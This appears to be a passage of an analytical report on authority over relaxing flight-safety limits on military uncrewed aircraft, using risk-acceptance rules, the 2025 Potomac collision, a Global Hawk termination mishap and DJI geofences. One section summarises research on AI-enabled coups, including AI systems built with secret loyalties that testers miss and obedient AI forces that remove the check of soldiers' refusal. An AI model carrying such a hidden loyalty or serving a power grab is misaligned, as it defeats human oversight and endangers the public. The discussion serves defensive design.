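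Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The auditors compared the projects with a 2021 memo on responsible AI, which is guidance, whereas Directive 3000.09 is binding. Still, the Pentagon office that helps teach staff about the memo had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. If nobody tracks how a system behaves after deployment, commanders may never learn that crews keep having to override the same limit.

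### Command authority and flight limits

A commander decides what an aircraft should do and how much danger the mission justifies, but the airworthiness authority decides how the aircraft may safely fly. For example, the Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-516B*, an older edition of its airworthiness criteria, uses words such as "acceptable" and leaves the office that applies the criteria to define and document their exact meaning for each aircraft. This is an engineering office, and it does this work long before a commander assigns the aircraft a task.

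A monitor can put both kinds of limit into one rule set. A reasonable division of authority follows from what each limit protects.

| Limit | What it protects | Who is best placed to judge a change |
|---|---|---|
| Load | The airframe | The airworthiness authority |
| Distance from a crewed aircraft | The other aircraft and its pilot | The airworthiness authority for the minimum, and the commander for any distance above it |
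| Geofence | Other people's airspace and people below | The commander, together with whoever controls the airspace |
| Area in which a weapon may fire | Civilians and friendly troops | The commander, within the rules of engagement |

The categories can still conflict. When a closer geofence requires a harder turn, as in the earlier example, a commander who has authority only over the fence must wait for an engineer to approve the higher load.

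### Who accepts which risk

MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, has a formal procedure for accepting risk. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity and by how likely it is during the life of an item. In the categories that Hobbs and Li reproduce, a catastrophic hazard can cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. The uncrewed MQ-9 that ran out of fuel in 2017 was worth about $10.3 million, so its loss falls into the same severity category as a death.

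Severity and probability together give a risk level, and the Pentagon acquisition rules behind the standard assign each level to an official.

| Risk level | Example | Who must accept it |
|---|---|---|
| High | A catastrophic accident likely to occur sometime in the item's life | The service's top acquisition official |
| Serious | A catastrophic accident that is unlikely but possible | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
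| Medium | A catastrophic accident so unlikely that engineers can assume it won't occur | The programme manager |
| Low | A negligible accident that occurs sometimes or less often | The programme manager |

None of these people is the mission commander. Under the standard, a representative of the aircraft's users must formally agree before an official accepts a serious or high risk, but that representative speaks for users in general and isn't necessarily the officer who needs a limit changed during a mission.

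The method also measures risk over an item's whole life, which suits a permanent design better than a ten-minute exception. Suppose that relaxing a limit once has a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying a $12 million aircraft. The standard's suggested numerical scale treats a probability between one in a million and one in a thousand as unlikely but possible, so the risk is serious. If crews relax the limit 50 times during the aircraft's life, the chance of losing it rises to about 0.5%, which is in the next category. The risk becomes high after about ten uses, and then only the service's top acquisition official may accept it. A commander who looks at one mission at a time still sees a small danger.

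### Can an official accept a risk during a flight?

The formal process is probably too slow to carry out during a flight, so officials would need to complete it beforehand. For urgent needs involving munitions that come under its non-nuclear safety board, the Department of the Air Force requires a memorandum signed by the board's chair. The memorandum must state how often each hazard occurs and identify any measures that already reduce it, and a team can't do that analysis while a fighter is in the air.

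The Pentagon has tried to speed up related decisions. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order on equipment for stopping hostile drones. Under the order, legal reviews of such weapons should take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the necessary information. If an approving official hasn't replied within 30 days, the requester must notify the defence secretary's office. Both time limits are far longer than a combat flight.

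Some provisions of the order would also suit flight limits. Officials may grant interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, and commanders should weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the equipment. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which creates a record of the refusal, whereas most safety procedures cover only decisions to take a risk.

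Before a mission, officials could accept the risk of each setting on an aircraft's monitor. Their approval would specify who may select the setting, for how long, under what conditions and how many times in the aircraft's life. A commander could then order an approved 6 g setting without waiting for an acquisition official, but couldn't add an 8 g setting. Hobbs and Li support adjustable limits in principle. They think a system's parameters, including those related to risk, must be modifiable because what counts as a needless intervention differs between missions.

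### What a commander knows and may not know

The case for letting commanders authorise overrides is that they can take current conditions into account and must answer for the result. An engineer who chose a limit two years ago can't know that a missile battery moved last night, and doesn't have to explain to a ground unit why its air support turned away. A commander can weigh the danger to the aircraft against the danger to other people.

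But the commander may not know what a limit protects, and the right decision about whether to override it can depend on that. Suppose a monitor limits an uncrewed jet to 4 g, and an approaching missile has a 20% chance of destroying it. Turning at 6 g would cut that chance to 5% but might break a wing.

| Turn | Chance that the wing breaks | Total chance of losing the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 4 g | Negligible | 20% |
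| 6 g, strong wing | 2% | About 7% |
| 6 g, weak wing | 20% | 24% |

These invented figures illustrate why neither the commander nor an engineer can decide alone. The commander's intelligence staff might be able to estimate how likely the missile is to hit, but only engineers can estimate how likely the wing is to fail. The commander should relax the 4 g limit if the wing is strong enough to make that the safer choice. An earlier hard turn may have weakened this particular wing, which would make the engineers' general estimate wrong.

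Accountability doesn't solve the problem either. A commander may sincerely accept responsibility for a risk without understanding it, and punishing the commander afterwards won't undo the death of a pilot in a neighbouring aircraft. An engineer, by contrast, might keep a limit too strict because he would be blamed for a crash, while someone else would bear the consequences of an abandoned mission.

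Text descriptions like Arkin's could partly solve this problem. Each flight limit could have a short explanation of what it protects, how much margin lies beyond it and which other limits depend on it. Before confirming a change to 6 g, a commander would read that the limit protects the wing and that engineers have tested the learned controller only up to 4 g. The second fact might matter more, and few commanders would think to ask about it.

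## How authority to relax limits can be abused

A commander who relaxes a load limit without knowing what it protects makes an honest mistake. Better information could prevent that mistake, but it would not fix other problems with authority over limits. In routine overuse, authorised people relax a limit so often that the exception becomes normal practice. An unauthorised command comes from someone with no authority over the aircraft, such as an enemy or a technician on the wrong frequency. In misuse from above, a high-ranking person uses genuine authority for an illegitimate purpose. A remedy for one problem may do nothing for another. For example, a password that keeps out strangers does not restrain a general who is entitled to it.

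None of the cases below involves a runtime-assurance monitor on a military aircraft. The Army's position broadcasts and the Global Hawk's termination receiver are analogies, because neither monitors a controller and corrects its commands. The geofences on DJI's consumer drones come closest, because software on the drone enforces them against the pilot.

### The Army's permission to fly without broadcasting

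On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was not transmitting ADS-B Out, a signal that reports an aircraft's position, altitude and speed at least once a second. Most aircraft in busy American airspace must transmit it. But as Insurance Journal (2025) points out, anyone on the ground can use it to follow a flight, so in 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exempted government aircraft on sensitive missions. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA left each agency to decide which missions qualified.

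Braman (2025), the Army's director of aviation, told senators in *Statement by Brigadier General Matthew W. Braman* that Army policy allowed the exemption only on sensitive or classified missions, not routine ones. A commander with authority to approve moderate risks had to decide when a flight needed it. At the time of the accident, that commander could delegate the decision to someone who could approve only low risks.

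The brigade that flew the helicopter defined "sensitive" broadly. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the definition included training flights to mission sites and flights along mission routes. It covered the accident flight, a yearly test of a pilot's proficiency. Braman said that rehearsals, exercises and proficiency flights made up 80% of the brigade's flying hours, so a definition that includes training could cover most of its flying. In a June 2023 letter quoted by FlightGlobal, an Air Force general wrote that the brigade flew "100% of their missions with the ADS-B off".

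Leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) told Braman that this figure appeared to contradict his account. Both could be true if the brigade classed nearly all its flights as sensitive, which would have made the exemption routine without any crew disobeying an order. But the figure comes from one letter, and the senators had to ask whether "missions" included training flights. In March 2025 Braman said the Army was still investigating how often the brigade had used the exemption and whether it had done so correctly.

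### Separating the policy from the faulty transponder

The helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B data. The brigade's procedures let the crew fly with the broadcast off, and the transponder could not have made the broadcast anyway. Investigators found the transponder's ADS-B function switched off and its time source set incorrectly. At least one of these settings had probably been wrong since the Army installed the transponder in April 2023.

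About eight minutes before the collision, the transponder changed to Mode S, which should also have started the ADS-B broadcast. The NTSB thinks the crew probably selected Mode S to make themselves more visible near the airport, although the brigade's procedures prohibited changing transponder modes in flight. The crew therefore seem to have tried to restore the protection, but the fault prevented the broadcast.

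The NTSB concluded that the missing broadcast "did not contribute to this accident", because radar was still tracking the helicopter and the airliner had no equipment to receive ADS-B. The case therefore suggests that a permanent exemption can hide a fault, but it is not evidence that overusing an exemption caused a crash. A unit that never expects to see its own broadcasts has little reason to notice that a transponder can't make them, and investigators found incorrect time settings on several of the battalion's other helicopters. Similarly, a crew that routinely disengaged a monitor could fail to discover that it was faulty until they needed it.

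The ban on changing modes also made each relaxation last the whole flight. A crew that needed to hide for ten minutes had to stay hidden until landing. The brigade's commander justified the ban by saying that pilots would spend time looking down at the controls, but according to the helicopter's manual, selecting Mode S takes two button presses. The NTSB recommended that the armed services let crews turn the broadcast on in flight.

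After the crash, the Army raised the level of commander who must approve flights without ADS-B Out, and by April 2025 it said there would be fewer such flights. Congress has struggled more to agree on a rule. According to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*, a Senate bill failed in the House by one vote after the Pentagon withdrew its support over the requirements for military aircraft. The House's own bill would require military crews to broadcast on non-sensitive missions, so its effect would depend heavily on who decides which missions are sensitive. Lawmakers announced a compromise in November 2026, but *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that they were still negotiating the military provisions.

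### The signal that destroyed a Global Hawk

On 29 March 1999 the Air Force lost a Global Hawk, a large uncrewed reconnaissance jet, on a test flight over the China Lake range in California. Like many test aircraft, it carried a flight-termination system, which lets range staff crash an out-of-control aircraft before it reaches a populated area. Staff at the Nellis range in Nevada were testing their equipment for a later Global Hawk flight and did not know that one was already flying within reach of their transmitter. The aircraft received their termination signal and, as designed, shut down its engine and dived into the ground. Air Force investigators blamed poor coordination of radio frequencies between the ranges for the loss, which came to about $45 million.

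Nobody involved meant any harm. The Nellis staff were authorized to test their equipment but had no authority over that flight, and the aircraft had no way to check whether the sender had that authority. Checking only that the sender belonged to the Air Force would probably not have saved the aircraft. The command would have had to identify the specific aircraft and flight.

If a termination receiver accepts only commands with the correct code, aircraft number and time, a wrong clock or a mistyped number could leave range staff unable to stop a runaway aircraft. A designer has to weigh the chance of losing a healthy aircraft against the chance of failing to stop a dangerous one. The choice is easier for a monitor's ordinary limits, because the aircraft can usually keep flying safely under the old rules while someone corrects a rejected command.

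### DJI's geofences

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, built geofences into its products to keep them away from airports and other sensitive places, and it controlled the exceptions. In less sensitive zones, users could unlock the drone themselves after verifying their identity. For the most sensitive zones, they had to send DJI evidence that they had permission, and the company could then unlock a particular area for a limited time. Some users instead altered the drone's firmware to remove the restrictions.

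DJI could also use its authority over the geofences to tighten them remotely. The Register reported in 2017 that the company had added no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State was using small drones as weapons. A private company made that decision, which many people would approve of, and it applied to every owner in the area who installed the update, whichever side they were on.

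DJI later gave up most of this control in some countries. It replaced many of the barriers with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, first in Britain and several other European countries in 2024, then in the United States in January 2025. The company argued that regulators hold the operator responsible for where a drone flies. Brendan Schulman, its former head of policy, objected that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety.

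The firmware problem should be smaller for a military buyer, because strangers do not have months alone with the aircraft. The supplier's power over the limits applies more directly to the military. A manufacturer that can change a limit across a whole fleet in an update can also remove it, and the operator may learn of this only afterwards. The Pentagon would have to approve each change itself to avoid depending on the company's current policy.

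### Misuse from above

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, researchers at the Oxford organisation Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. They start from the premise that people who attempt a coup have always needed others to drive the tanks and guard the broadcasting station, and that those people can refuse. In August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

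If AI systems did the soldiers' work and obeyed whoever was at the top of the chain of command, soldiers could no longer check that person's power by refusing orders. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A leader might openly make the systems loyal to himself, someone might secretly build in a loyalty that testers fail to find, or a few people might have exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's. A monitor's rule set is most directly relevant to the first. It could also limit what a controller with a secret loyalty can do, if the same person hasn't corrupted the monitor.

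Some limits would stand in a plotter's way much more than others.

| Limit | What a plotter would gain by relaxing it |
|---|---|
| Area in which a weapon may fire | The aircraft could attack the capital. |
| Permitted targets | It could attack government buildings or army units that stay loyal. |
| Domestic use | It could carry out armed missions at home without a lawful order. |
| Load, speed or angle of attack | It could turn harder or fly faster. |

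Aerodynamic limits matter less for preventing abuse, because an aircraft limited to 4 g can threaten a parliament almost as well as one that can pull 6 g. They still matter a little, since someone who disengages a ground-collision monitor could fly even an unarmed aircraft into a building. But engineers can generally design the controls on changing load and speed limits with mistakes and emergencies in mind, and keep the most demanding safeguards for limits on area, target and domestic use.

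A limit on domestic use is hard to write because the monitor can compare a position with a map but can't determine whether an order to fire is constitutional. Forbidding flight over the home country would prevent training, since all the American test flights described earlier took place over or near the United States. A ban on releasing weapons outside test ranges would be more practical, but it would also block a lawful defence against an attack from the air.

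A corrigible monitor, meaning one that obeys authorised people, offers no protection against a head of state whom its designers have authorised to relax the rules alone. Arkin's positive override has the same gap because it requires one operator to accept responsibility, which will not stop someone who wants the attack. Davidson et al. recommend AI systems that refuse to help with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and wider sharing of control over the most capable systems. For a monitor, the simplest counterpart is to require two institutions to agree before the rules can be relaxed.

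This danger may not apply soon, because today's uncrewed aircraft still depend on ground crews, who can refuse to fuel or arm them, as soldiers always could. The argument also rests on reasoning and historical comparison, since nobody has attempted such a coup. A plotter with enough influence could order engineers to replace the monitor itself, but that would take longer than changing a setting and involve more people who might refuse or talk. The argument seems strongest as a reason to settle the rules while human crews are still numerous, because a leader who already commands an obedient force has little reason to accept new limits on it.

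### Hostile tightening

Someone can disable a force by tightening its limits, although discussions of abuse usually concern loosening them. An intruder might shrink the permitted area to a small circle around the base, or prohibit weapons use everywhere. These limits would pass an acceptance test because the aircraft can obey them safely, even though it could not carry out its mission. The Global Hawk's termination signal was an extreme version of this, since it left the aircraft no options.

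Coup plotters could use the same method. They rarely need to defeat the whole army if most of it stays in its barracks, so they might relax the limits on the few aircraft they control and tighten the limits on all the others. Safeguards that make it difficult to relax limits would then delay loyal units trying to restore their original limits.

Ordinary faults can have a similar effect on a fleet. At a light show in Melbourne in July 2023, as many as 440 of 500 drones tried to make emergency landings in a river, and almost 350 were lost, according to *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a white paper from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Nobody attacked the drones, but when hundreds of aircraft share one backup response, anything that triggers it in all of them at once can remove most of the fleet.

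A partial remedy is to treat undoing a restriction added after takeoff differently from relaxing an approved limit. Officials have already accepted the risks of the rules the aircraft took off with, so an operator could have standing permission to return to them after checking that the restriction was not imposed for a genuine reason, such as a controller closing the airspace. Relaxing limits beyond those rules would still need new approval. Commanders could also let one person tighten a single aircraft's limits immediately but require a second person to approve a change to the whole fleet.

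### What secure runtime assurance adds

An ordinary monitor protects the aircraft from its primary controller without checking that the monitor's own rules and data are genuine. Secure runtime assurance, as TII describes it, also protects the monitoring system against attack. It encrypts communications, controls access, and monitors the drone's computers for intrusions and its flight for dangerous movements. A second flight controller runs alongside the first and takes over if the first appears to have failed or come under an attacker's control.

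TII designed the system for fleets, with three layers. Each drone can detect and respond to problems by itself. In the middle layer, a more capable drone combines information from those around it, or the drones reach a consensus before acting. At the top, a ground station can override the other layers. The software grades each problem from A, such as a slightly miscalibrated sensor, to D, such as a cyberattack on the whole fleet's control system. Grade D problems go straight to the ground station.

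These measures would make it harder for an outsider to send a false limit, and the consensus option could keep one compromised drone from misleading the rest. They do little about overuse, because intrusion-detection software would classify an authorised operator who relaxes a limit every day as normal. They may even worsen misuse by those in command, since they protect the ground station's power to override every drone, regardless of who controls the station.

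TII also uses machine learning to detect intrusions, which brings back the verification problem the monitor was supposed to solve. The white paper gives no false-alarm rate, and even a very low rate matters in a fleet. If a detector checks each drone once a second and gives a false alarm once in a million checks, a single drone has about a 3.5% chance of a false alarm in a ten-hour flight. For 20 drones, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 50%. It would be safer to let the learned detector warn people or request a stricter rule set, while simple, verified software selects which rules apply.

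### Choosing safeguards

| Safeguard | Helps most against | Main gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightening is easier than relaxing | Routine overuse | Hostile tightening | A mistaken restriction can end a mission |
| Two-person approval | Stolen credentials, one person acting alone | Approvers who answer to the same superior | Delay |
| Signed rule files | Unauthorised commands | Authorised people with bad intentions | Valid changes fail if a key or clock is wrong |
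| Time limits | Routine overuse | People who keep renewing | A limit may return during a fight |
| Logs outside the chain of command | Overuse and misuse from above | They work only afterwards | Secrets may leak, and someone has to read the logs |
| Limits no one can alter in flight | Misuse from above, stolen credentials | Changes made on the ground | No answer to an unforeseen need |

Making limits easier to tighten than to relax makes sense when the stricter setting is also the safer one. The brigade at Fort Belvoir did the opposite, because its crews could start a flight with the broadcast off but were not supposed to turn it on later. A tighter flight limit can't take effect automatically, though, because the aircraft has to be able to stay within it.

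Two-person approval can be safer and faster than it sounds if any two of several officers can give it. Suppose each officer answers within a minute 90% of the time, and an enemy has a 1% chance of stealing any one officer's credentials.

| Who must approve | Approval arrives within a minute | An enemy can approve |
|---|---|---|
| One named officer | 90% | 1% |
| Two named officers | 81% | 0.01% |
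| Any two of three officers | 97% | 0.03% |

These invented figures apply only if the officers act independently. If all three report to the same general, he can order two of them to agree, which removes most of the protection against misuse by their superiors. A legislature's representative or a separate command would be more independent but slower to reach.

Approval can also become a formality. Near Washington, controllers routinely let helicopter pilots keep their own distance from airliners once the pilots reported seeing them, a practice called visual separation. An Army instructor told the NTSB that he sometimes answered before he had spotted a distant aircraft. The investigators called this "normalization of deviance", the gradual acceptance of practices that depart from the rules. They applied the term to visual separation and not to the ADS-B exemption, but the same could happen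 to a second officer who receives the same request on every flight. That officer should at least have to see what the limit protects and how often crews have relaxed it recently.

Signed rule files are the most direct defence against unauthorised commands. The approving office uses a secret key to compute a signature from the file's contents, and the aircraft checks it with a matching public key. If anyone changes even one number, the check fails. The file should also identify the aircraft and the period in which it is valid, and carry a sequence number so that the aircraft rejects an old file that would relax the limits again. A signature alone is not enough, because the stray command in the Global Hawk case came from people with genuine Air Force equipment, and because a valid signature does not reveal the signer's motives.

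Putting a time limit on each exception makes overuse visible, because a crew that wants one on every flight has to keep asking. But even without jamming, the aircraft could be lost if an exception expires in the middle of a fight, and a long exception turns into a permanent one. Tying exceptions to a phase of the mission, such as the time inside a threatened area, may work better than setting a fixed number of minutes.

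Logs are most useful when the people who relax the limits don't also control the records. In March 2025 Braman would not commit to giving Congress the Army's policy memo on flying without ADS-B Out, according to the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). In another letter from the committee, senators asked what audits ensured that only sensitive missions used the exemption. Yet the FAA, which is outside the Army, already had data showing no ADS-B broadcast from the accident helicopter in the two years before the crash. It gave this data to investigators three weeks after the accident. Someone must therefore have a duty to review an outside log and ask questions about it, and for military flights that person needs a security clearance. Logs deter a plotter less, because he expects to control the investigators if he succeeds.

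Limits that nobody can alter in flight protect against both stolen credentials and sudden orders. A plotter would have to change the software on the ground, where more people could notice. But these limits also leave the least room to correct for anything the designers overlooked. At some time between 10:10 and 10:15 on 11 September 2001, the vice-president authorised fighters to shoot down hijacked airliners, according to the 9/11 Commission (2004). The last hijacked aircraft had already crashed at 10:03. An uncrewed fighter with an unalterable ban on firing over the United States could not have carried out that order, while one that required two institutions to agree might have received permission even later. A designer could reserve the unalterable ban for targets that no lawful order is likely to include, such as the legislature's building, and let two institutions relax the other limits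 by agreement.
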